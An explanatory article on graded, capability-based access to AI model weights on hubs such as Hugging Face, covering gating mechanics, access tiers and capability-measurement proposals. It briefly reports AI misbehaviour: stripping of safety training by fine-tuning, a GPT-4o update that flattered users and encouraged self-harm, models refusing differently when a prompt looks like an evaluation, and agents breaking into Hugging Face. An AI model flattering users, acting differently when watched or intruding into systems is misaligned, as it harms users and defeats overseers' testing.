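# Capability-Tiered Hosting of AI Models and Verified-Researcher Access to Their Weights

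## Model hubs, downloadable weights and the case for graded access

Anyone can now download most of the models on public hosting sites. Under capability-tiered hosting, a site would attach conditions to some of them. A visitor might have to accept terms of use, prove their identity, or convince a reviewer that their institution and purpose justify a copy. The strictness of the conditions would depend on the model's capabilities, above all on how much it could help someone trying to cause serious harm. Researchers and policy writers have proposed versions of this arrangement, but as of October 2026 no large site appears to run all of it.

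### Weights, hubs and hosted access

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model gets better at its task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text. The finished file contains whatever the model has learnt, so a person who has the file and a strong enough computer can both use the model and alter it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that weights are therefore both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which can, for example, write the conclusion of an essay. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, though older papers often use "open source" for much the same thing.

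A model hub is a website that stores and distributes models uploaded by its users. The best-known one is run by Hugging Face, a company based in the United States and France. According to its documentation, each model has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change to the files. Developers upload files to the repository, and visitors download them. The uploader can describe the model's limitations and biases on an accompanying page called a model card.

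With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet, either through a web page (as with ChatGPT) or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can log requests, limit how many each user sends, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. When OpenAI first sold hosted access to its language model GPT-3, it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (spam, for instance) and those it would judge case by case. It could enforce these categories because every request passed through its machines.

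Users who download a model must supply the hardware to run it, which hosted access spares them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each, even with the model compressed and before the cost of servers. Renting machines is often more practical, and small models run on a personal computer. The hardware requirement therefore excludes some people who might misuse a large model, but it doesn't stop anyone who has money.

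### Why nobody can recall a download

Once users download a model's weights from a hub, they can run the model on their own machines. The developer receives no record of their requests and has no account to suspend.

Safeguards and corrections are also hard to enforce once a model's weights are public. Developers of hosted models use filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can ship the same filters with open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can trivially switch them off. Safeguards trained into the model itself are harder to remove, but a determined user can still undo them through fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a comparatively small set of new examples. Thousands of text models already in circulation have been modified this way. A developer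 who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that nobody can make users install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason not to.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem of withdrawing open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

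A hub keeps some control over a model after release. In 2024 comments to a US government agency, Hugging Face said a platform can post warnings, steer people towards safer models, restrict access to the file or remove it, and argued that these steps drastically reduce a model's availability. That seems right for casual users, but the steps don't affect copies people already have or files shared by torrent, a method of sharing directly between users' computers that xAI used to release its Grok model. A hub can therefore loosen a restriction at any time, but tightening one affects only people who do not yet have the file. This makes it much harder to correct a tier that was too loose at the start than one that was too strict.

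### Where the idea came from

Developers tried partial release before there was much theory about it. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it studied possible harms. Shevlane thought model size was a very imprecise control, since the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not only at producing fake news. He also criticized the release of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft's researchers published without the last piece of code needed to generate text because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not run the chatbot or found a substitute for the missing code and could run it in full. He concluded that withholding part of the information cannot separate good uses from bad ones.

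His alternative was structured access, in which the developer gives people a controlled interaction with the model and prevents them from modifying or reproducing it. He accepted that a developer could send a file only to a select group, but objected that the developer cannot take the file back and the recipients can pass it on. He therefore preferred to keep models in the cloud, with different levels of access for different kinds of user. He also suggested a "GitHub for structured access", a central repository whose overseers would make informed and consistent decisions about who could do what with each model. This is probably the closest precursor of a tiered hub, although his repository would mostly not have distributed weights.

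A year later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued against treating release as a choice between open and closed, and set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. A downloadable model differs from a fully open one mainly because the developer withholds components other than the weights, such as the training data. A developer could also gate the intermediate levels by choosing who gets access. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, considered gating a useful barrier but an unreliable one once people have the file, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot monitor this. In a recent example, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked 12 days after a release that was supposed to begin with hosted access only.

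Seger and colleagues argued for treating the most capable models as a separate case. They accepted that publishing the code of ordinary software has helped defenders more than attackers. They expected the balance to shift toward attackers for increasingly capable AI models, because users can strip out safeguards, fixes take a lot of research and often do not work well, and developers cannot ensure that people running old copies get improvements. Their examples of extreme harm were help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the worst of these. They recommended keeping some future models closed "at least initially", until better safety methods or a more resilient society made release safe.

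### The size of the hubs

Any scheme of this kind now has to work across millions of models. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the platform. theCUBE Research reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or by more than 2,000 a day. No team of reviewers could examine each new model carefully.

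Perhaps hubs would not need to test every model and could test only the few hundred that matter most. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories, which would be around 44,000 models, account for 99.2% of downloads.

The problem with this shortcut is derivatives, which people make by fine-tuning, merging or compressing other models. Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had over 113,000 derivatives on the hub in March. The summer report that Constellation Research quotes put the count at 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. A derivative with only a handful of downloads can retain most of its parent's abilities without the safeguards. Redistribution is also normal on these sites and doesn't indicate bad intent.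 Hugging Face found that independent developers, many of whom compress and repackage other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. A restricted tier would prohibit something that part of this community ordinarily does.

### Five premises

Graded access would let a hub give a dangerous model's weights to people who will study them and refuse people who might misuse them, instead of releasing the weights to everyone or to no one. This is worth doing only if five conditions hold.

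1. Testers can measure a model's dangerous capabilities well enough to put it in the right tier. This has to include abilities that emerge only after someone modifies the model, which Seger and colleagues wanted every risk assessment to cover.
2. Reviewers can tell which applicants should have a copy.
3. The file stays with the people they approve, the holders. A leak can come from a holder who shares the file on purpose, from carelessness, or from theft.
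4. No equally capable public model appears first, or so soon afterwards that the restriction hardly matters.
5. Research loses less than security gains.

A rough formula shows how these fit together. Let *h* be the harm per month that misuse would cause if anyone could download the model, *k* the fraction of that harm which the gate prevents, *r* the monthly value of the research that the gate blocks, *T* the number of months until an equal public model exists, and *F* the fixed cost of testing the model and setting up the review. Restriction is worthwhile when

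(*hk* − *r*) × *T* > *F*.

Measurement provides an estimate of *h*, while *k* depends on both how applicants are approved and how well the file is contained. If *T* is short, the security gain and the research loss both shrink, because misusers and researchers whom the hub turned away can use the public model instead. When public models improve quickly, restriction therefore wastes effort more than it hurts science. A leak is worse, since *k* falls towards zero while *r* stays about the same, because people who obey the rules still have no copy. The formula leaves out a good deal (for example, it treats harm as steady over time, which doesn't fit a single catastrophe), and credible numbers for *h* are hard to find. But it does show that restriction is worthwhile only if *hk* exceeds *r*, meaning that the gate keeps out more harm than good research, however long the lag or cheap the administration.

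In Premise 3, the tiered hub departs from the earlier work it builds on. Shevlane and Solaiman both considered sharing files selectively but doubted that access would stay restricted. The strictest tier of graded access also shares files selectively, though it requires more paperwork.

### The case for openness

Most of the argument for open weights concerns what people can do with them that they cannot do through an API. Researchers get a model that stays the same from one experiment to the next. Hugging Face complained in its 2024 comments that API providers force version changes and process inputs and outputs invisibly, and that both confound findings. Casper and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the risks of open weights, credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. Open weights also let people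 check a company's claims without its permission, which matters most when those people have no commercial tie to the company.

Privacy is a more everyday reason. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't send its records to anyone else. It also keeps access to the model if a supplier changes its prices or retires it. Governments have similar motives. With open weights, they can adapt a system to local data and law and run it on domestic hardware. Hugging Face cites South Korea's programme of national AI developers as an example.

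The most prominent recent statement of the position is a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that restriction follows. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones. These commercial interests are a reason to read the letter carefully, though the list soon became less one-sided. By early August, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about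 AI development*, counted 235 companies, with OpenAI among the later arrivals.

This objection applies less to tiers than to a general ban. A tiered hub would leave almost all of its 3 million models as they are, and customers who want a cheap model for private documents would rarely notice. Hugging Face told the US government that gating could widen the range of people with access, even while keeping their number small, if an independent organisation approved specific, well-motivated projects. The objection is much stronger for the most capable models, because the models capable enough to restrict are likely to be the ones that safety researchers badly want to study closely and defenders want to practise against.

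Solaiman warned that an organisation which controls access to a model is still making critical decisions, and that this adds to the concentration of power. Shevlane had a partial answer. He argued that handing out a tool lets each person use it as they like but gives nobody a say over how others use it, and that people who already have authority and money often gain most from a new tool anyway. He wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access, so that developers would not decide alone. On a hub, the owner would decide by default. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia last year and has described concentration of power as the biggest risk in AI. If regulators clear the sale, the company deciding who gets access will belong to Nvidia, which has promised to keep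 the platform open to every model builder.

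## The four access tiers and what each one controls

An access tier is a set of conditions that a person must meet before downloading a model. The four tiers differ mainly in how much someone has confirmed about the applicant before releasing the file.

### Definitions

In the public download tier, anyone can download the file. Most models on Hugging Face are in this tier, and visitors can download them without an account, as the French technology site Clubic points out.

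A click-through gate releases the file once the user shares contact details and accepts terms. The user supplies the details, and nobody checks them.

Under identity-verified access, the host must confirm who the applicant is before the download starts, for instance by checking a passport or relying on a university's login system. This establishes the applicant's identity, but not whether they have a good reason to want the model.

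Vetted-researcher access also requires a reviewer to assess the applicant's institution, purpose and safeguards. The reviewer can reject an applicant whose identity has been verified.

Proposals often fail to distinguish identity checks from vetting. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, recommends that developers use verified-access programmes to let only credentialed researchers download frontier models above some safety threshold. A credential such as a university post shows who somebody is, so a programme that admitted everyone with the right credential would be identity-verified access. It would be vetted-researcher access only if a reviewer also asked what applicants planned to do with the weights and where they would store them.

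In the table, the host is whoever runs the gate, which may be the hub or the model's author.

| Tier | What the host learns about the user | What it can enforce | What it can revoke | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | A network address, and an account name if the user has logged in | Nothing about who downloads | The file's presence on its own site, for everyone at once | Refuse one person, or list who has copies |
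| Click-through gate | Username, email address and whatever the user types into the form | No download without an account and accepted terms | One account's further downloads | Tell whether the answers are true, or recognise a refused person under a new account |
| Identity-verified access | A confirmed name | Exclusion of particular people | One person's further downloads, under any account | Judge the person's purpose, or see what happens to the copy |
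| Vetted-researcher access | A confirmed name, plus evidence about institution, purpose and safeguards | Conditions that the applicant must meet first, such as secure storage or a contract with the institution | Further downloads, and the contractual right to keep the file | Confirm that the holder has deleted every copy |

The revocation column shows less improvement across tiers than one might hope because no tier lets a host recall a file. Stricter tiers mostly give the host better information at the start and a known person to pursue afterwards.

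That second advantage affects how much protection the terms of use provide. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to military uses that the licence prohibited, and concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. A contract with a university probably provides more protection than a box ticked by an anonymous account, because the university is identifiable and has assets and a reputation. But the contract can still be enforced only if somebody discovers the breach.

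### How gating works on Hugging Face

Hugging Face already offers a click-through gate to any author who uploads a model. *Gated models*, the company's documentation for the feature, describes how it works.

1. The author switches on access requests in the model's settings. Every model starts ungated, so there is no gate unless the author wants one.
2. The author chooses between automatic and manual approval. Automatic approval is the default, and it gives users the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. With manual approval, each request waits in a list until the author accepts or rejects it.
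3. The author can add fields to the form, including text boxes, checkboxes, a date, a country list and drop-down menus. The documentation's example collects a company name and an intended use, and has the user tick a box promising non-commercial use.
4. The user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and submits the form. After approval, the user can download the files in the browser or with a script that presents a token, a password-like string tied to the account.
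5. The author can download an access report. It lists each applicant's username, displayed name and email address, the status of the request, and the times of the request and the decision.
6. The author can change any decision later, without notice. Rejecting users blocks them from the files and from applying again. Cancelling an approval returns the request to the waiting list. A newer option, reset, makes the user accept the terms afresh and submit a new request.

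Rejecting a user after approval stops only new downloads. The user loses access to later versions of the files, and software that fetches the model from the hub each time it starts will stop working, but someone who intends to misuse the model can avoid both problems by saving a copy.

The access report similarly records whom the author approved but not whether they downloaded anything. An author who needed to contact everyone holding the file, for example after discovering a dangerous flaw, would have a list that included people who never downloaded it and omitted anyone who got it from an approved user.

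Approval goes to individual accounts, never to a whole organisation. Members of the organisation that publishes the model can skip the request unless it turns on an extra setting, and its administrators can skip it even then. Paying organisations can also put several models behind one gate. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a single approval then covers every model in the collection, including any the organisation adds later. This is convenient for licensing, but a hub that graded models by capability would have to prevent it, because approval for a weak model would automatically extend to much stronger ones added afterwards.

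### Who decides, and what anyone checks

On Hugging Face, a model's author decides who gets access. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user complained about a refusal and was told that Meta's employees were making the decision and that Hugging Face in principle does not intervene. This was one forum member's answer, but it agrees with the documentation, which gives authors complete control over access.

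Applicants sometimes find the results hard to understand. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had Meta's approval through its website but found that this did not grant access on Hugging Face. Rejected users cannot reapply, so some have appealed publicly on the model's discussion page. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720, an independent researcher who wanted to use Meta's SAM 3.1 model to help label images of industrial materials, asked the company to reopen the request. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, also appealed and asked whether Meta needed more information, which suggests that the refusal came without a reason. Model authors can give a reason of up to 200 characters but don't have to.

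The hub verifies very little about its users. The documentation describes no check on the name, employer or purpose that a user enters. The hub determines only the user's rough location, which it infers from their network address when an author has chosen to exclude people in the European Union. These limited checks fit the feature's purpose. Hugging Face's *Organizations* page recommends access requests to organisations that need to track users for licensing or privacy reasons, and *Gated models* gives early research releases as a common use. Neither page presents gating as protection against dangerous capabilities.

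Authors can add stricter checks. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to apply on a Meta website. The documentation explains how an author can collect Hugging Face usernames through an outside process like this and run a script that accepts the people who pass. An author could therefore run identity-verified or vetted-researcher access on the hub today by choosing manual approval and doing the checking elsewhere. The hub already has the software to refuse downloads, but it lacks a service that confirms who is requesting them.

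It also has no published mechanism for gating a model against its author's wishes. Its own sanction is to remove the model. It took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*. Capability-tiered hosting would need a gate that the hub sets and the author cannot switch off.

### How many models are gated

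The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal download logs. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 different models in all, and paid annotators to record, among other things, whether visitors had to agree to something before downloading each one.

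Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025: 2.4% went to models that only asked users to accept conditions, and 1.2% to models that also required them to share information. Both shares were zero up to 2022. The share for models that only asked users to accept conditions rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025, the last year of the data. Longpre and colleagues conclude that gating is on the rise, which is true when 2025 is compared with all the earlier years together.

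These are shares of downloads, not the proportion of models with a gate. The annotators looked only at popular models, and their sample is equivalent to about one in a thousand of the 2,669,509 public repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted on 28 February 2026. The small uploads that make up most of the hub could be gated more or less often. The annotators also recorded only what a visitor sees, which is the same whether a person or a script approves the request. The share of downloads that followed a human decision is therefore unknown, though it must be smaller than 3.6% in this sample.

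The 2,875 models in the study accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, exactly the share that Hugging Face's spring survey attributed to the 200 most downloaded models. If the survey used the same data, as seems likely, those downloads were spread over nearly 3,000 models and five years, and a hub would have more work picking out the few models that matter for testing than the survey implied.

### Four hard cases

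A user who gives a made-up name and a disposable email address and ticks "I agree" has click-through access, however strict the terms. This is still true if the model's author reads the form and approves it manually, because the author has not confirmed the name. Manual approval is a way of handling requests and can be used in any of the three gated tiers. Payment is harder to classify. Some authors release a model only after the user has paid, and a card payment is some evidence of identity, but unless the payment company passes on a name it has verified, the author learns little about who the user is.

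A student working under an approved professor is harder to classify. Suppose the professor has vetted-researcher access and the student needs the model for a thesis. The professor could lend the student her token or put the file on a shared drive, and the hub's records would show only the professor. If the reviewer approved a named group that included the student, the student is an authorised holder. If the reviewer approved only the professor, the student's copy is a leak, even if the student is trustworthy, because nobody approved the student to hold the restricted weights. The student might instead send prompts to a model running on the professor's server without receiving the file. That is hosted access, with the professor as provider, and it may be the easiest arrangement to defend. Reviewers would have to decide in advance which of these arrangements an approval permits, since all three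 look like ordinary lab work.

A gate restricts access to only one repository, so users can get around it if the same hub hosts an ungated copy of the model. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had waited a long time for Meta to approve access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Another member suggested ungated copies uploaded by a group called Unsloth, and the user decided to use them. Nobody in the thread appeared to regard this as evasion.

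This suggests distinguishing the tier that a host assigns from the tier that actually applies. Number the tiers from 0 for public download to 3 for vetted-researcher access, and let a model have *n* copies with tiers *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. Its effective tier is

min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

A model with a thousand copies behind strict vetting and one public copy has an effective tier of 0. New copies can lower the effective tier but never raise it. Any derivative that keeps the dangerous ability should count as a copy, and a hub would find these hardest to spot. An exact duplicate has the same checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) as the original, so a hub could find duplicates automatically. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its weights and therefore its checksum. Uploaders can declare which model they started from, but the hub's records often missed this, so Longpre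 and colleagues had annotators trace each model's ancestry by hand.

The last case is a torrent mirror, which has no operator who could check anyone. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of Hugging Face models that nobody can take down. Users need no account, and the site publishes the official checksum with each file so users can confirm that their copy matches the original. This removes one of the better reasons to use the official source, the risk that someone has tampered with the file. Any model on such a mirror is effectively at tier 0.

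The site's claims of permanence deserve some doubt. It appeared to list fewer than ten people sharing each of its trending models, and its torrents also download from Hugging Face while the original is still there. It says it covers models under the permissive Apache-2.0 and MIT licences, which should exclude many gated models, but its advertisement for a forthcoming service shows a user fetching Llama 4. The method works with any file, so a single person with a copy of a restricted model could start a torrent of it.

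### When other hubs have no gate

Hugging Face is the largest of several model hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) also covers Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. PyTorch Hub loads models directly from GitHub repositories, so publishing there takes little more than a GitHub account.

The effectiveness of a gate on one hub depends mainly on whether the developer wants it. If the developer does, and has released the weights nowhere else, the gate restricts access until someone who has passed it uploads a copy to another site. The second site's operators may not know that the file is restricted, and they aren't bound by the first hub's terms. Cooperating hubs could share checksums and refuse exact copies, but this would miss compressed and fine-tuned versions.

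If the hub imposes the gate on a developer who wanted an open release, the developer can publish elsewhere. The hub then loses the traffic and its ability to post a warning beside the file. In the notation used earlier, *k*, the fraction of harm that the gate prevents, falls to the fraction that a few extra minutes of searching would prevent. That delay may prevent a good deal of casual misuse, but it is likely to do very little against people planning a serious attack, who are the main reason for having a strict tier. A hub acting alone could therefore enforce a restriction that the developer supports, but restricting an unwilling developer would take agreement among the hubs or a law that binds them all.

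*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly copies spread once a file is public. It traced models on Hugging Face whose safety training other people had removed. Users had repackaged each original in compressed form 2.4 times on average. The copies sat under separate accounts, in formats for different software, and on other registries such as Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers. Taking down the original repository leaves these copies in place. This evidence does not test a strict gate, because the redistributors could take the files freely and had no agreement to break.

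Fear of restrictions can lead people to download copies of models. In November 2026 bloggers were urging people to download their favourite open models while they could, Qazinform reported, because they worried that Hugging Face might close after its sale to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Delangue, replied that it was not going anywhere. If a hub announced a stricter tier some weeks before it took effect, people would have a much better reason to stockpile models.

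### Pressure on the hubs to close

The same month, Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's head of policy, warned on a TechCrunch podcast that hackers might force open platforms to restrict access. Her warning followed a run of intrusions. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during the summer, and Clubic reports, citing the security company Wiz, that at least nine AI development platforms disclosed break-ins in October. Solaiman said the openness that makes a community like Hugging Face distinctive also makes it a target. She feared that open source would close just as it had won so much public support.

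The four tiers apply to people who download a model and are meant to protect everyone else from it, whereas the restrictions under discussion apply mostly to people who upload and are meant to protect the platform from its users. According to Clubic, platforms could let only verified members publish models, or could examine developers' profiles before giving them certain functions. Estadão's *Novos ataques hackers ameaçam fechar o modelo open-source de IA* likewise describes stricter identity checks, prior approval and tighter control over what developers publish.

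Hugging Face has so far preferred closer monitoring, tighter network controls and more frequent replacement of its administrators' access tokens, though Solaiman acknowledged that smaller platforms may be unable to afford such monitoring. GitHub has made it harder to publish on npm, its registry of JavaScript code, but has kept the registry open. If hubs started verifying uploaders, they could defend download gates more easily, because they would know who had posted an ungated copy and could stop that person from posting another. Clubic expects that verification would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part.

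## Matching a tier to a model's measured capability

A hub with all four kinds of gate would still need a rule for assigning models to them. Three recent proposals tie access to capability. One, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, covers only AI tools for biology. The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) covers all AI systems, and *Beyond the Binary* covers the most capable open-weight models. The proposals rely on different evidence of capability, so they can place the same model in different tiers.

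### NTI's four risk levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out NTI's design, drawn up after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts and a workshop in September 2025. It sorts tools that make predictions or designs from biological data into four risk levels. In the table below, "full model" means the code, training data and weights together.

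| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences from many forms of life, never validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Only to other identifiable, legitimate users |
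| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy, and probably does not work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Prohibited |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Prohibited |

Level 1 is fully open. Level 2 requires an identity, level 3 adds a reason, and level 4 adds a project. For hosted access, each level above the first has the requirements of the level below it. In the access tiers defined earlier, level 1 is public download, level 2 is close to identity-verified access, and levels 3 and 4 are lighter and heavier versions of vetted-researcher access. NTI has no level that requires only a click-through, and at levels 3 and 4 Carter and Butchello suggest a signed agreement instead of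 a ticked box.

To find a tool's level, the developer considers how much the tool could help bring about any of the misuse scenarios listed for eight types of tool. Carter and Butchello adapted this list from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Three risk factors then count towards a higher level: the developer trained or validated the model on new experimental data, it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across a wide range of organisms. New data matters because data is the main bottleneck in this field, so a model trained on measurements that nobody else has may be able to do things other models can't.

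The levels have no point scores or cut-offs. Carter and Butchello say that best practices for assigning them do not exist yet, and that a proper assessment needs knowledge of weapons development and likely attackers that many developers lack. Of their four example models, the general sequence model has the widest reach but sits at level 2, below a narrow model for a single virus, so closeness to a misuse scenario apparently counts for more than breadth. Even with these examples, two careful developers could easily disagree by a level.

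### MAIAM's three tiers and four axes

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) names its tiers after the systems' intended uses. Tier 1, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited models for teaching, with open weights. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves research and development. Its weaker models may have open weights, while stronger ones may require registration, identity checks and a gated download or hosted access. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for the most capable systems. The public cannot download these, and vetted organisations use them under arrangements that include logging and revocation. Since nobody can revoke a downloaded file, Tier 3 seems to mean hosted access, and vetted-researcher downloads would belong mostly in the upper part of Tier 2.

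An assessor grades each system on four axes:

- **Capability**, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and evaluations of dangerous abilities.
- **Autonomy**, on a scale from 0 (only answers prompts) to 4 (can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed). Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability scores point to Tier 2.
- **Domain consequence**. A system specialised for biological design, defence, aviation or financial markets gets a higher tier than a general-purpose system of equal capability.
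- **Usage and safety**, meaning the purpose for which the developer offers the system and the evidence that it behaves safely.

The system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S).

A developer can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. If the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe, or if someone has shown that its safeguards can be removed, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or provisionally moves up a tier.

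Taking the maximum makes the scheme cautious, but also more likely to place a harmless model in too high a tier. Suppose each of the four axes has a 10% chance of overstating a harmless model's tier, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one axis does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The rule is much less protective when only one axis could reveal the danger. If a model's only worrying ability is one that a specialised test would detect, and nobody runs that test, low scores on the other axes leave the model in a low tier.

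Toh and Jain also define the widest permissible access as the largest *X* for which expected harm *R* stays within a limit *R*_max set by a regulator. *X* runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download), and *R* depends on capability, autonomy, domain and how much control the host keeps, which falls as *X* rises. The definition implies that access should narrow as risk grows, but Toh and Jain put no values on *R* or *R*_max and don't try the scheme on real models. The formula also leaves out the research that a restriction blocks, which is *r* in the break-even formula given earlier, though they accept that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks for weak models.

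One proposal is to have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. Developers can grade their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Legislators are slow and use coarse thresholds. NTI relies more on developers and hosting platforms.

### Thresholds in *Beyond the Binary*

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a simpler structure. Most models would stay open, and the verified-access programmes mentioned earlier would cover frontier models with clear scientific value. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. The proposal leaves the safety thresholds between these groups to AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It suggests that they use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

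It also gives a good reason why a single threshold for "biology" would not work. It compares two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies report concentrated on specialised design tools and concluded that they could not autonomously produce a pandemic pathogen. The report by the research institute RAND looked mainly at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance. Both concluded that an attacker still needed substantial expertise. A test designed for a language model that explains laboratory work would reveal little about a model that outputs protein sequences, and vice versa.

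### What could set the level

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Regulators like compute because developers can count it before the model exists. But as training methods improve, a given amount of compute buys more capability, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum tier. Compute is probably close to useless for biological tools, since a small model trained on rare data may matter more than a large one trained on public sequences, and NTI doesn't list it as a risk factor. Compute thresholds also miss modifications. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models,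 observes that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible compute, far below any threshold for a significant change.

**Benchmarks** are standard sets of tasks with known answers, which a hub could run itself at modest cost. Scores can be misleading if the questions were in the training data, and they stop distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right. The bigger problem is that general skill is an indirect measure of danger. *Beyond the Binary* notes that in mid-2025 the open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, although Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible help to people making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The scores can't show whether R1 carried a similar risk or the benchmarks missed what worried Anthropic.

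**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test directly for abilities that would help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. They are the most relevant evidence, and Toh and Jain want to use them to choose between Tier 2 and Tier 3. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' methods. For hacking challenges, one developer reported the share of tasks its model solved at least once in 30 attempts, and another used 12 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would pass 79% of the time with 30 attempts, 46% with 12 and 5% with one. A hub couldn't compare these results without knowing the number of attempts, and several developers in the comparison reported no tests.

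Refusals also make capability harder to measure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Refusals are part of what users get from a hosted model, but a low score caused by refusals would be a poor reason to put downloadable weights in a loose tier.

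Whether a model refuses can depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that gave models paired requests, one framed as an evaluation and the other as real use. OLMo-3's chat version refused more often in the evaluation framing, while models from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families tended to refuse more in the real-use framing. Because the direction of the effect differs between models, a hub could not correct for it with one adjustment.

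According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find flaws in a similar closed one. The open model's own scores may also leave out this indirect risk. A modest open model closely related to a much stronger closed model might therefore deserve a stricter tier than its abilities suggest, but none of the three proposals grades models on this relationship.

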